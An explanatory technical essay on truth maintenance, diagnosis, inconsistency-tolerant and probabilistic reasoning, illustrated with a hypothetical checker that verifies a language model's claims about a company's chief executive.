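*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, also 1987) presented the General Diagnostic Engine, which uses an ATMS to find diagnoses with any number of simultaneous faults. Earlier programs had mostly looked for a single faulty component. The engine also proposes measurements that would narrow down the diagnoses. At Acme, one such measurement might be asking the board secretary whether Dana is still chief executive. A reliable "yes" would rule out the register as the cause and leave the six pairs. Checking the translation by hand and finding it faithful would eliminate only two pairs, so asking the secretary is probably the better first step.

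### Getting conflicts from a solver

A designer can obtain nogoods from an SMT solver without building a full ATMS. The checker passes the solver each formula with its assumptions attached: "if P, then p", "if R, then r" and "if G and T, then q". The solver then checks whether all the assumptions can be true together. If it returns "unsat", the unsat core lists the assumptions in the conflict, with G and T as separate entries.

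A core can be misleading in two ways. First, it may contain unnecessary assumptions, as in {P, R, G, T, S}. The signing rule would then look like a possible cause, although rejecting it would leave the contradiction in place. To remove unnecessary assumptions, the checker can leave out one at a time and rerun the solver. If the rest are still contradictory, the omitted assumption was unnecessary.

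The other problem is that a core usually describes only one conflict. If the checker rejects R after seeing the first core, the payroll contradiction remains. Reiter's method deals with this by building a tree of possible rejections and exploring the smallest ones first. With minimal cores, the search for Acme could run like this:

1. The solver returns {P, R, G, T}, and the checker tries rejecting each member.
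2. Without P, the remaining assumptions are consistent, so {P} is a diagnosis.
3. Without R, the solver returns {P, E, L}. That conflict does not involve G or T, so the checker can reuse it in their branches.
4. The checker adds E or L to each of these three branches and confirms that the six resulting pairs remove both contradictions. It skips pairs that include P, because rejecting P alone is enough.

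This takes nine solver calls, not counting any needed to shrink the cores. The example now has ten assumptions and therefore 1,024 environments, but the checker doesn't have to examine most of them.

Cores can also show why the checker approved a claim. To confirm that Dana may sign, the checker gives the solver the knowledge base and ¬s. The resulting core yields either {P, S} or {B, C}, but not the whole label. The supporting rules listed in one of ARc's Valid findings might be incomplete in the same way. If an operator corrects the register and searches for approvals that relied on it, the search could flag an approval that still has a second justification, so the operator should rerun the check before withdrawing the approval.

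### The cost of keeping every label

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments, and in the worst case an ATMS has to consider them all. Labels can become long even when nothing is wrong. If a conclusion depends on ten facts, each with two independent sources to protect against a single error, its label has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, environments, one for each combination of sources. Diagnoses also multiply. Ten unrelated contradictions with four suspects each would produce 4¹⁰ minimal diagnoses, more than a million.

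De Kleer argued that such cases are rare and that an ATMS can be practical with 1,000 assumptions. Most contradictions involve only a few assumptions, and a small nogood eliminates a large share of the environments. For example, a nogood with two assumptions eliminates a quarter of them.

De Kleer's program also represents each environment as a string of bits, one per assumption, so that it can merge or compare environments very quickly. It stores only the smallest nogoods. Later designs avoid computing unneeded labels. Tatar and Iwanowski's *Aspects of Efficient Focusing* combines *focusing*, which restricts the work to environments of current interest, with *lazy* evaluation, which postpones work until its result is needed. Their method also generates diagnoses one at a time, starting with the preferred ones. A checker using these methods could limit its labels to the claims in the current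 answer and stop once it had a few good candidate diagnoses.

If the checker needs only one consistent state, a system like Doyle's may take less computation. Doyle says the time for an update grows no faster than the cube of the number of beliefs involved, provided no justification has a list of statements that must be out. With such lists, the time can grow exponentially. De Kleer acknowledged that the older systems are better suited to finding one solution and the ATMS to finding them all.

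### Can a ranking replace the record of reasons?

AGM theory does not record justifications for beliefs, which caused a problem earlier when Dalal's operator kept s after dropping p. Gärdenfors suggested that an entrenchment ordering could serve much of the same purpose as recorded reasons. If Dana's authority to sign comes only from being chief executive, the designer can rank "p or s" no higher than p, and the contraction rule given earlier then removes s along with p. If Dana also chairs the board, the designer can rank "p or s" higher than p, and the rule keeps s.

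Dixon and Foo (1993), in *Connections Between the ATMS and AGM Belief Revision*, used this idea to simulate the ATMS. Their algorithm calculates entrenchments from the recorded justifications, then uses AGM expansion and contraction to change environments. They proved that the result behaves the same way as an ATMS.

del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, proved a more general result. In a *foundations* theory, an agent holds a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. In a *coherence* theory such as AGM, beliefs only have to fit together, and the agent changes as few as possible. Del Val showed that the two are mathematically equivalent.

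The two approaches are equivalent but not equally convenient. When the checker receives the statement that Dana chairs the board, a truth maintenance system adds a justification, while a system based on entrenchment has to move "p or s" up the ranking, and perhaps many other statements with it. Doyle argued that if a ranking really contains all the information in the reasons, updating the ranking must take roughly as much work as updating the reasons. He had no precise analysis of the work needed to update a ranking, because AGM theory does not specify how rankings change.

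Gärdenfors argued that tracking reasons isn't worth the effort, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. This objection is weaker for a checker, because a solver can produce the justifications as it works and register entries often go out of date. Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman also cited experiments in which people forgot their reasons and kept beliefs after the evidence for them had been discredited. Doyle replied that a useful program need not reason as people do.

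A truth maintenance system can imitate this persistence. Doyle's method gives every statement an extra justification when the program first accepts it, and that justification is valid unless someone has directly challenged the statement. The checker would then still accept that Dana could sign after it dropped the register entry, even without the second reason. A company that relies on the checker to approve contracts should probably leave out the extra justification.

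### Dependency records for language models

Researchers have recently begun to attach similar records to the output of language models. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example, a program that follows a conversation and checks whether what the participants have established still supports the model's next statement.

A language model, called the Interpreter, first classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting or revising. A symbolic program then updates a *dependency map*, which links each claim to the claims it depends on and marks it as active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. A new statement is *grounded* if it matches a recorded claim and every claim that one depends on, directly or indirectly, is active or resolved. The program checks this by following the links, without calling a language model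 again. It can also follow the links in reverse to list every conclusion that depends on a withdrawn claim.

He and colleagues tested whether the map helped language models answer questions about changing information. In ReviseQA, the model sees a set of premises edited seven times and must decide after each edit whether a conclusion still follows. In FactConsolidation, the model receives a long list of facts in which later entries replace some earlier ones, and the harder questions require it to combine several current facts. The table compares results when the model is given the full text, retrieved passages, or evidence selected with the map.

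| Test | Model | Full text | Retrieval | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, all seven answers right | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| ReviseQA, all seven answers right | GPT-4o | 16.1% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| FactConsolidation, combined facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 4.0% | 64.2% |
| FactConsolidation, combined facts | GPT-4o | 6.0% (shortest lists only) | 13.0% | 73.8% |

The models are old, and stronger ones may gain less. The benchmarks also supplied the updates in structured form for these runs. When GPT-4o had to extract the updates from plain text, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points on ReviseQA and on the shorter FactConsolidation lists. Ordinary conversation is harder to record. In a scripted discussion among three engineers, the best Interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 63% of the turns exactly right. At the four turns where a claim's standing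 or the engineers' awareness changed, its accuracy was only 30%.

Another test measured how well the program traced the effects of a withdrawn claim. Checking only direct dependents gave the right list of affected claims in 13 of 64 cases, while following the links all the way gave it in all 64. The method guarantees this result if the map is correct. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain of claims, and 61 when given the full record. The symbolic program's main advantages here are therefore speed and repeatability. It answers a query like this in under a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns.

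Unlike an ATMS, the dependency map treats a claim as grounded only if *all* its recorded supports stand. Suppose s rests on p and the signing rule, and someone then adds a second reason for s, that Dana chairs the board. The program puts this evidence in the same list, so giving up p still makes s ungrounded, even though the new evidence would be enough. The extra support also makes s more fragile, because s now becomes ungrounded if the board's records are wrong. Recording the second argument as a separate claim would avoid this.

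The program also doesn't diagnose contradictions. If a participant explicitly contradicts an earlier claim, the program marks the earlier claim as abandoned. He and colleagues prove that the active claims are always free of conflicts that the Interpreter has recorded, but two active claims could still contradict each other if the Interpreter missed the connection.

*Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* describes a system that checks information before a language model stores it, and sorts it into working memory, summaries, an archive or a bin for contested content. In the paper's tests, the system produced significantly fewer false memories on existing benchmarks. The bin lets the model set a disputed claim aside, but the sorting does not show which other memories depend on that claim.

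Two systems from October 2026 are closer to the original idea. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* records the basis for each verdict when an agent stores it, and checks that record before the agent relies on the verdict again. In the main test, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer verification calls. *PACMI* describes itself as a truth maintenance system for an agent's memories in ordinary language. A language model judges how new evidence affects those memories, within fixed constraints.

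None of the four systems appears to be a true ATMS, which would keep a label of alternative environments for each statement and a store of nogoods. Their records also depend on a person or program identifying the reasons. *PACMI* takes its links between memories from human annotation and leaves finding them in raw text to future work. A symbolic checker has an advantage because its solver can supply a justification for each inference. But the solver can't identify G or T, so the designer has to enter both as assumptions.

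## Can a checker go on working with an inconsistent knowledge base?

The Acme knowledge base was consistent until the generator's claim arrived, but a knowledge base can also contradict itself. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) traces many such conflicts to programs that extract facts from text and to merging data from different sources. Suppose an operator imports Acme's board minutes, which record Lee's appointment. The knowledge base now holds p (Dana is chief executive), q (Lee is chief executive) and r (they are not both chief executive).

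### How one conflict proves everything

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, a result known as *explosion*. Let x be any statement at all, such as "Every airline ticket is refundable". The proof takes four lines:

1. p ∧ q, from the two stored entries.
2. (p ∧ q) ∨ x, because "A or B" is true whenever A is.
3. ¬(p ∧ q), which is the stored rule r.
4. x, because line 3 rules out the first half of line 2.

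The same four lines also prove "No airline ticket is refundable".

An inconsistent knowledge base can't be true even on its own, so a solver returns "unsat" whatever claim or negated claim the checker adds to it. The verdict depends only on which test the checker runs first. A checker that tests for entailment first approves every claim, including any refund a chatbot promises, while one that tests for contradiction first rejects every claim.

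The checker should therefore test the knowledge base for conflicts together with the facts of each question before it approves or rejects anything, as ARc does when it looks for an Impossible finding before a Valid one. Testing the rules only when the operator loads them can miss conflicts. For example, the two rules about parental leave described earlier are consistent until someone asks about a full-time employee who started three months ago. Testing each question requires one more solver call per question.

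On its own, the extra test prevents baseless verdicts only by stopping the checker, so a dispute over Acme's chief executive would also block questions about refunds. Removing every conflict in advance is often impractical. Nentidis and colleagues report that the available methods for finding all conflicts do not scale to most modern knowledge graphs. Logicians and database researchers have developed several ways to keep reasoning while conflicts remain.

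### Reasoning from consistent subsets

A *repair* is a consistent part of the knowledge base that would become inconsistent if the checker put back anything it had left out. Repairs resemble the remainders used in belief revision, but the checker uses them only to answer questions and does not change the stored entries. Most versions keep all the rules and leave out only facts. Marcelo Arenas and others introduced the method for databases in 1999, and in 2010 Domenico Lembo and others adapted it to ontologies, which are formal vocabularies with rules about their terms.

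Suppose Acme's knowledge base also records that the head office is in Toronto (h), and has a rule that whoever is chief executive may sign contracts. It then has two repairs. One contains the facts p and h, the other q and h, and both contain all the rules. Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2020), in *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases*, define three ways to answer a question from repairs:

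- A *cautious* answer accepts what follows from every repair.
- A *more cautious* answer accepts only what follows from the facts that all repairs share, together with the rules.
- A *brave* answer accepts what follows from at least one repair.

| Claim | More cautious | Cautious | Brave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's head office is in Toronto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acme has a chief executive | No | Yes | Yes |
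| Dana may sign contracts | No | No | Yes |
| Dana and Lee are both chief executive | No | No | No |

"Acme has a chief executive" follows from p in one repair and from q in the other. The more cautious method does not accept this claim because the repairs share only the fact h, which does not imply it.

The brave method accepts both "Lee is chief executive" and "Lee is not chief executive", so it is a poor basis for approving claims but useful for detecting conflicting entries. A checker could approve a claim if the cautious method accepts it and reject the claim if the cautious method accepts its negation. If the cautious method accepts neither but the brave method accepts at least one, the checker could report that its entries conflict.

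Cautious answers take the most computation. According to *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026), they are coNP-complete even for DL-Lite, a family of deliberately simple ontology languages in which brave answers are easy to compute. The more cautious method is also easy there, because it leaves out every fact involved in a conflict and so doesn't have to choose between them. Nentidis and colleagues describe a system that accepts every answer the more cautious method accepts, rejects every answer the brave method rejects, and calls a solver only for the rest.

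One false entry can still prevent the checker from accepting many true ones. If the knowledge base wrongly records that Acme closed in 2019, that entry conflicts with every later record of the company's activities. One repair keeps the false entry and drops all the later records, so the cautious method no longer accepts any of them. A designer can avoid this by considering only the repairs that keep the most facts, or by giving more weight to facts from trusted sources.

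Another option is to rank conflicting facts. If the minutes outrank the register, only the repair with q remains, and all three methods give Lee as chief executive. But Bienvenu and Bourgaux show that when such a ranking leaves some conflicts unresolved, even brave and more cautious answers can become intractable to compute with the kinds of preferred repair they study.

Removing only facts is a mistake when a rule is at fault. With the airline's faulty rules about denied boarding, a repair would keep the rules and drop part of the passenger's account. If the rules contradict each other even without any facts, no repair exists, so every claim trivially follows from "every repair". In 2016, Thomas Eiter and others extended the method to cases where the rules may also be wrong.

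### Belnap's four values

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer whose sources may disagree. A statement's value in this logic records what the sources have reported, which may differ from what is true:

- T: at least one source asserts the statement, and none denies it.
- F: at least one source denies it, and none asserts it.
- B: sources both assert and deny it. This is a *glut*.
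- N: no source does either. This is a *gap*.

"Not" swaps assertion and denial. The sources count as asserting "α and β" if they assert both parts, and as denying it if they deny at least one. The last four columns of the table give the value of "α and β" for each value of β.

| α | not α | β is T | β is B | β is N | β is F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | T | B | N | F |
| B | B | B | B | F | F |
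| N | N | N | F | N | F |
| F | T | F | F | F | F |

The surprising entry is F for the conjunction of a glut α and a gap β. A source denies α, which is enough to deny the conjunction, and no source asserts β, so nothing supports the conjunction.

In this logic, a conclusion follows if it has the value T or B whenever all the premises do. This blocks the last line of the explosion proof. Suppose p ∧ q is a glut and x is a gap. Line 2 holds because the sources assert p ∧ q, and line 3 holds because they also deny it. But no source asserts x, so line 4 does not follow.

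However, the same step also fails when there is no conflict. If p → s means "not p, or s", the checker can no longer infer from p that Dana may sign, because p might be a glut (both true and false). A designer can avoid this by treating the rule as an instruction to mark s as asserted whenever p is.

With rules of that kind, a dispute can spread unnoticed. At Acme, p and r together deny q, while q and r deny p, so both p and q are gluts. The signing rule marks s as asserted and nothing denies it, so s has the value T even though it rests entirely on a disputed entry. *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (2024) reports that plain four-valued reasoning is more permissive than the brave method. For example, the claim that Dana and Lee are both chief executive counts as asserted because its value is B, but no repair supports it.

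The checker can keep a contradiction from affecting unrelated conclusions if it records what each conclusion depends on. Shapiro (1987), in *Relevance Logic in Computer Science*, describes a logic that labels each derived statement with the hypotheses behind it, which keeps contradictory contexts apart. De Kleer's nogoods serve a similar purpose. With such a record, the checker could warn that s depends on a glut.

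Four values are also too few when the sources themselves report in four values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* gives the example of a server that receives the value T for a statement from one computer and B from another. The server needs more values to keep the two reports distinct.

### Arguments that attack each other

Formal argumentation also keeps the conflicting entries, but works out which conclusions survive the objections to them. An argument is a chain of rules that leads from facts or assumptions to a conclusion. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026), a program for exploring such arguments, uses both strict rules and *defeasible* rules, which normally hold but have exceptions. One argument *rebuts* another by reaching the opposite of one of its conclusions, and *undercuts* it by showing that one of its defeasible rules does not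 apply.

The program labels every argument "in", "out" or "undecided". It starts by labelling the arguments that nothing attacks "in". It then labels an argument "out" if any "in" argument attacks it, and "in" if all its attackers are "out". The program repeats these steps until no label changes, then labels the remaining arguments "undecided".

For Acme, one argument is that the register lists Dana, and the person listed normally holds the post. Another is that the minutes record Lee's appointment, and the person appointed normally holds the post. Given r, each rebuts the other, so both are undecided. The argument that Dana may sign is also undecided, because it depends on the register. Unlike Belnap's logic with simple rules, this method automatically treats s as disputed too.

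Suppose the operator then notices that the minutes are newer and adds a rule that a register entry proves nothing about the period after a later appointment. The rule undercuts the argument for Dana, so that argument is now labelled "out" and the argument for Lee is labelled "in". The register entry stays in the knowledge base. If the operator finds that the minutes were only a draft and suspends the new rule, both arguments return to their old labels.

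One of ABDA-NL's built-in examples is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about who owned a baseball. Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, and one rule treats such testimony as normally sufficient. A second rule undercuts the first because the testimony was inconsistent. From 38 rules, 19 facts and 20 assumptions, the program builds 77 arguments and finds 24 attacks. It accepts that both men have a legitimate claim to the ball but rejects the conclusion that Popov had possession.

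In ABDA-NL, a language model answers questions about the case and translates users' sentences into rules. A deterministic program, rather than the language model, computes the labels that show which arguments are accepted. The user sees each proposed rule in English and in formal notation before approving it, so a mistranslated rule is added only if the user overlooks the error.

Bienvenu and Bourgaux prove that one kind of preferred repair corresponds exactly to the *stable extensions* of a set of arguments. A stable extension is a group of arguments that do not attack each other but together attack every argument outside the group. ABDA-NL's labels are more cautious than answers based on all the stable extensions. For example, while the arguments for Dana and Lee are both undecided, the conclusion that Acme has a chief executive at all is also undecided.

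### A language model inside the logic

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a source of evidence within a *paraconsistent* logic, one in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. The program prompts the model separately to verify and to refute each simple statement. If the model can do both, the statement is a glut, and if it can do neither, the statement is a gap. The logic has an extra truth value for unusable replies, but the experiments produced no such replies. Without that value, "and" and "not" work as in Belnap's table.

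The program stores each of the model's replies so that it stays the same throughout the reasoning. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound and complete when a model supplies the values in this way. The proof covers only the inferences, so a wrong reply can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

The test of the paired questions used 400 question-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half of the answers were wrong. The baseline was to ask a model once whether each answer was true or false. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

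| Benchmark | Models | Score, one question | Score, two questions | Share judged with two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

Asking two questions raised the score by about six points on average, but it used roughly twice as many tokens, and the models gave no verdict on about 46% of the pairs. The two-question score leaves out those pairs, while the baseline had to judge every one, so the comparison favors the two-question method. The baseline might also have improved if it could skip its least certain cases. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

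A glut may reflect the model more than the evidence. On SimpleQA, the GPT models produced gluts for 59.0% of the pairs and almost no gaps, while the Claude models produced gluts for 19.6% and gaps for 30.4%. Since the pairs were the same, much of the difference must come from how readily each model agrees that it can verify or refute something.

Allen and colleagues then applied the method to a knowledge base about medicines, which held 28 general rules and 200 facts about drugs in 16 classes. The program derived another 712 statements and asked GPT-4o to verify and refute each one. It found 92 gluts, in which the knowledge base supported a statement and the model refuted it. In 11 of them, the program had inferred that a beta-blocker, a type of heart medicine, was safe for people with asthma. In another 25, it had inferred that an opioid was not addictive.

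In these cases the model was right and the rules were wrong. A checker that relied on this knowledge base would approve a chatbot's claim that a beta-blocker is safe in asthma and reject a correct warning. Searching the rules for contradictions would not reveal the errors, because false rules can be consistent with each other. The conflict appears only when an outside source contradicts what follows from them. A classical program that added the model's contradictory answers to the knowledge base could derive any statement from it, but the paraconsistent one could still use the correct rules, such as the one that classes ibuprofen as a painkiller.

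The test was easy in one respect, since Allen and colleagues planted the false rules themselves and chose errors that contradict well-known medical facts. It doesn't measure how many subtler errors the model would miss, or how often it would flag a correct rule as false. The model also needs information about the subject. It can't verify or refute claims about an unfamiliar code name such as "compound7", and it probably couldn't check claims about the chief executive of a small company like Acme either. Allen and colleagues suggest giving the model relevant documents in such cases.

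### Does tolerance only postpone the choice?

One objection to all these methods is that somebody still has to decide. A doctor who asks whether a patient with asthma can take a beta-blocker needs an answer, not a report that the sources disagree. Allen and colleagues treat gluts as legitimate states of information that need no repair, and leave revision to future work. But the rule about beta-blockers is false and dangerous, and labeling its consequences as gluts does not correct it.

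Even if a knowledge base should eventually become consistent, making it so reliably can take time, and people need to use it in the meantime. Slater (2007), in *paraconsistent logic and computer science*, quotes this argument from the computer scientist Arnon Avron, who credits it to Belnap. Acme's checker, for example, can go on answering questions about refunds while an operator phones the board secretary. Choosing between the conflicting entries immediately, without new evidence, could delete the correct one.

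Some questions can be answered without choosing between the conflicting entries. If a supplier only needs to know that Acme has a chief executive, the cautious method can confirm it whichever entry is wrong. Other questions depend on which entry is right, and the checker still needs a way to handle their answers. If it withholds every disputed answer, a correct statement that Lee is chief executive will not reach the user, just as if the checker had accepted the register's entry. When the answer is withheld, though, the user or an operator can learn that the entries disagree.

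The reply therefore succeeds only if someone then looks for evidence. An operator will soon notice explosion, because the checker suddenly approves or rejects everything, but a tolerant checker can run for years with the same dispute in its knowledge base. Kekatos and colleagues mention methods that measure how inconsistent a set of statements is, and a company could use one to see whether its unresolved conflicts are accumulating.

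## How should a checker decide which side is wrong?

To find out which suspect is most likely at fault, a checker needs an estimate of how often each one fails. *Syntax-based default reasoning as probabilistic model-based diagnosis* (Lang, 2013) describes how the General Diagnostic Engine identified likely faults in machines. It gave each component a prior probability of failure, assumed that components fail independently, and used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after each observation. Lang treats sources of information as components that may be faulty.

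### Putting numbers on the suspects

Suppose that Acme's register entries are wrong 2% of the time (P), rules like r 0.1% (R), the generator's answers 10% (G) and translations 5% (T), and that these failures are independent. The figures are only illustrative, and real error rates vary widely. Before the contradiction, the chance that all four assumptions hold is

0.98 × 0.999 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.837.

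The contradiction rules out that case and leaves the other 0.163. A wrong register entry is one way for the four not to hold together, so its whole 2% lies within the part that remains:

P(register wrong | contradiction) = 0.02 / 0.163 = 0.123, or about 12%.

The same division gives 61% for the generator, 31% for the translation and 0.6% for the rule. The total is slightly over 100% because more than one can fail at once. *Sound, Complete, Linear-Space, Best-First Diagnosis Search* (2020) uses a common shortcut that scores only the minimal diagnoses, then scales the scores to add up to 1. For Acme, this shortcut gives the register 11%.

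Now a second generator, with its own translation and the same error rates, also contradicts the entry. If the entry and the rule are both right, both claims must be wrong. The chance that one claim goes wrong, through either the generator or the translation, is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145. The chance that the entry or the rule is wrong is 1 − 0.98 × 0.999 = 0.021. For n independent contradictions,

P(register wrong | n contradictions) = 0.02 / (0.021 + 0.979 × 0.145ⁿ).

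| Independent contradictions | Register entry wrong | Rule wrong | First generator's claim right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 2 | 48% | 2.4% | 43% |
| 3 | 83% | 4.2% | 75% |

No number of contradictions can push the register's figure above about 95%, because a wrong rule would explain them all equally well.

The formula uses only the fact that the assumptions cannot all hold, and does not use the names that the generators give. If all three name Lee, the case against the register is even stronger, provided that independent mistakes would rarely produce the same name.

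Improving the generator changes which component is most likely to be wrong. If the generator's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, then after a single contradiction the probability of being wrong is 25% for the register, 13% for the generator and 63% for the translation. A company that upgrades its generator but keeps the same translation step should therefore check the translation first.

### When the generators share a mistake

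The rise from 12% to 83% assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the second and third generators only repeat the first one's error, perhaps because all three learned it from the same web page, and that the translation is the same each time. The later claims then fail exactly when the first one does, so they add no evidence, and the probability that the register is wrong stays at 0.02 / 0.163, or about 12%. If each answer is translated separately, repeated contradictions make a chance mistranslation less likely, but the probability rises only to about 17%.

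Partial copying also greatly weakens the evidence. If the second claim automatically matches the first in being right or wrong half the time, and is independent otherwise, the probability that the register is wrong after two contradictions is about 20%, not 48%.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing two of the best models from rival companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

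More recent tests found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

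A checker's designer needs to know how often a second model is wrong when the first one is, and how often the two then give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both: of the cases in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The designer could measure this on questions with known answers before deciding how much a second generator's vote should count.

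A different kind of evidence can help more than another generator. In the second contradiction at Acme, a rule requires the chief executive to be on the payroll, but the payroll list omits Dana. If the payroll rule is wrong 0.1% of the time and the list 2%, and both are independent of the other suspects, the register's figure rises to 87% after only one generator has contradicted it, which is higher than it gets with three independent generators.

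### Rankings or probabilities?

An entrenchment ordering needs less input than this, since the designer ranks the statements without estimating how often each is wrong. At Acme, the natural order is the rule first, then the register entry, then the generator's claim.

With such a ranking of individual statements, the checker rejects the claim about Lee whether one generator makes it or fifty do. A full entrenchment ordering also covers compound statements, so a designer could rank "at least one of these three generators is right" above the register entry. But the designer has to make that judgment for every combination that might arise.

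*The Observer-Situation Lattice* (2026) presents a system similar to a simple ranking. It gives each belief the highest credibility that any relevant source assigns it, and when beliefs contradict each other, it removes the less credible ones. Fifty copies of a rumor therefore count for no more than one, which is useful when models share their mistakes. The drawback is that the system also gives no extra weight to agreement among independent witnesses.

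Rankings and probabilities also differ in how they handle large sets of claims. In an entrenchment ordering, a conjunction is as entrenched as its least entrenched part, so "all 100 entries in the register are right" ranks as high as the least entrenched entry. But if each entry independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is about 13%. A ranking cannot represent the sensible view that each entry is probably right but at least one is probably wrong.

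A strict ranking gives the same results as probabilities when the error rates are far enough apart. If the register were a million times more reliable than a generator, no realistic number of generators that shared some of their mistakes could outweigh it. At Acme, a claim is only about seven times as likely to be wrong as the register entry, so three independent claims are enough to outweigh it.

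Lang considers the case where nobody knows the error rates. If every source has the same very small chance of failing, almost all the probability is split equally among the explanations with the fewest failures. For Acme's first contradiction, P, R, G and T would each get about 25%. After the payroll contradiction, nearly all the probability would go to the register, since its failure alone explains both. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* notes that without the assumption of equal rates, two sets of failures are comparable only if one contains the other, so the seven minimal diagnoses at Acme could not be ranked.

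Counting failures also makes duplicates matter. In Lang's example, a knowledge base with one copy of p and one of not-p is tied, and adding a second copy of not-p breaks the tie. Accidentally importing the same file twice could therefore settle a dispute without new evidence.

Rankings usually come from a designer's judgment, while error rates can come from audits. Checking a few hundred register entries against reliable records would show whether 2% is roughly right. A rate as low as 0.1% is much harder to establish, because an auditor would have to check about 3,000 rules without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. Few companies have that many rules of one kind, so the figure for R would also be a judgment.

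The conclusion may not need precise figures. If the register's error rate were 1% instead of 2%, the probability that the entry is wrong after three independent contradictions would be 71%, and if it were 5%, the probability would be 93%. The designer's estimate of how often the generators make the same mistakes matters more.

### Letting a solver weigh the beliefs

A *weighted MaxSAT* solver can do this weighing. Each statement has a weight, which is the penalty for rejecting it, and the solver finds the consistent set of statements with the lowest total penalty. If each weight is the logarithm of the odds that the statement is right, and errors in the statements are independent, this is the most probable consistent set.

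At Acme, the rule has a weight of 6.9, the register entry 3.9 and each generator's claim 1.8, which accounts for errors by both the generator and the translation. When one claim conflicts with the register, the solver rejects the claim because it has the lowest weight. Two claims have a combined weight of 3.5, slightly less than the entry's, so the solver still rejects the claims. Three have a combined weight of 5.3, so it rejects the entry instead.

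The solver chooses one complete explanation, which can be misleading. If the designer gives G and T separate weights, the solver rejects the register entry after just two contradictions, even though the chance that the entry is wrong is only 48%. A wrong entry is more likely than any single alternative (two wrong answers, two mistranslations, or one of each), but less likely than the alternatives combined.

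Researchers first applied this method to language models to make a model's answers consistent. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model about 85 animals and plants and stored its answers, weighted by its stated confidence. The constraints, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", came mostly from an existing database. When the model accepted both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate, the solver dropped the second answer, because dropping the first would have conflicted with many other answers. The solver raised accuracy, measured as F1, from 69% to 86%.

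The solver could also make a correct answer wrong. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but each of several other answers, such as that rats have tails and catch mice, was weak evidence that rats are cats, and together they outweighed the correct answer. Tails and mouse-catching are both common among animals of this kind, so treating them as separate evidence for "cat" is much the same mistake as counting copies of one report as separate reports.

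*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, which uses a second model to estimate which answers support or contradict each other, so it does not need constraints written in advance. In one example, the first model gives Tbilisi as the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects the conflict, and a solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

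On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 with the smaller of two models. With the ready-made constraints it reached only 0.862, perhaps because many of those rules have exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues did not know in advance how much to trust each model, so they added a parameter to balance them and tuned it on questions with known answers. The best value varied by task.

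*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) presents REFLEX, which also generates its own rules. It repeatedly asks the model why each possible answer might be true, asks whether the model accepts those reasons, and passes the resulting network to a solver. On three sets of science questions, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied rose from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy barely changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9%, from 74.0% to 75.0%, and from 80.2% to 80.0%.

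A likely reason is that REFLEX's rules and answers came from the same model, whereas BeliefBank's constraints added information from outside the model. In one REFLEX failure, the model assigned high confidence to two false statements, that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver then changed a correct answer about deltas to fit them.

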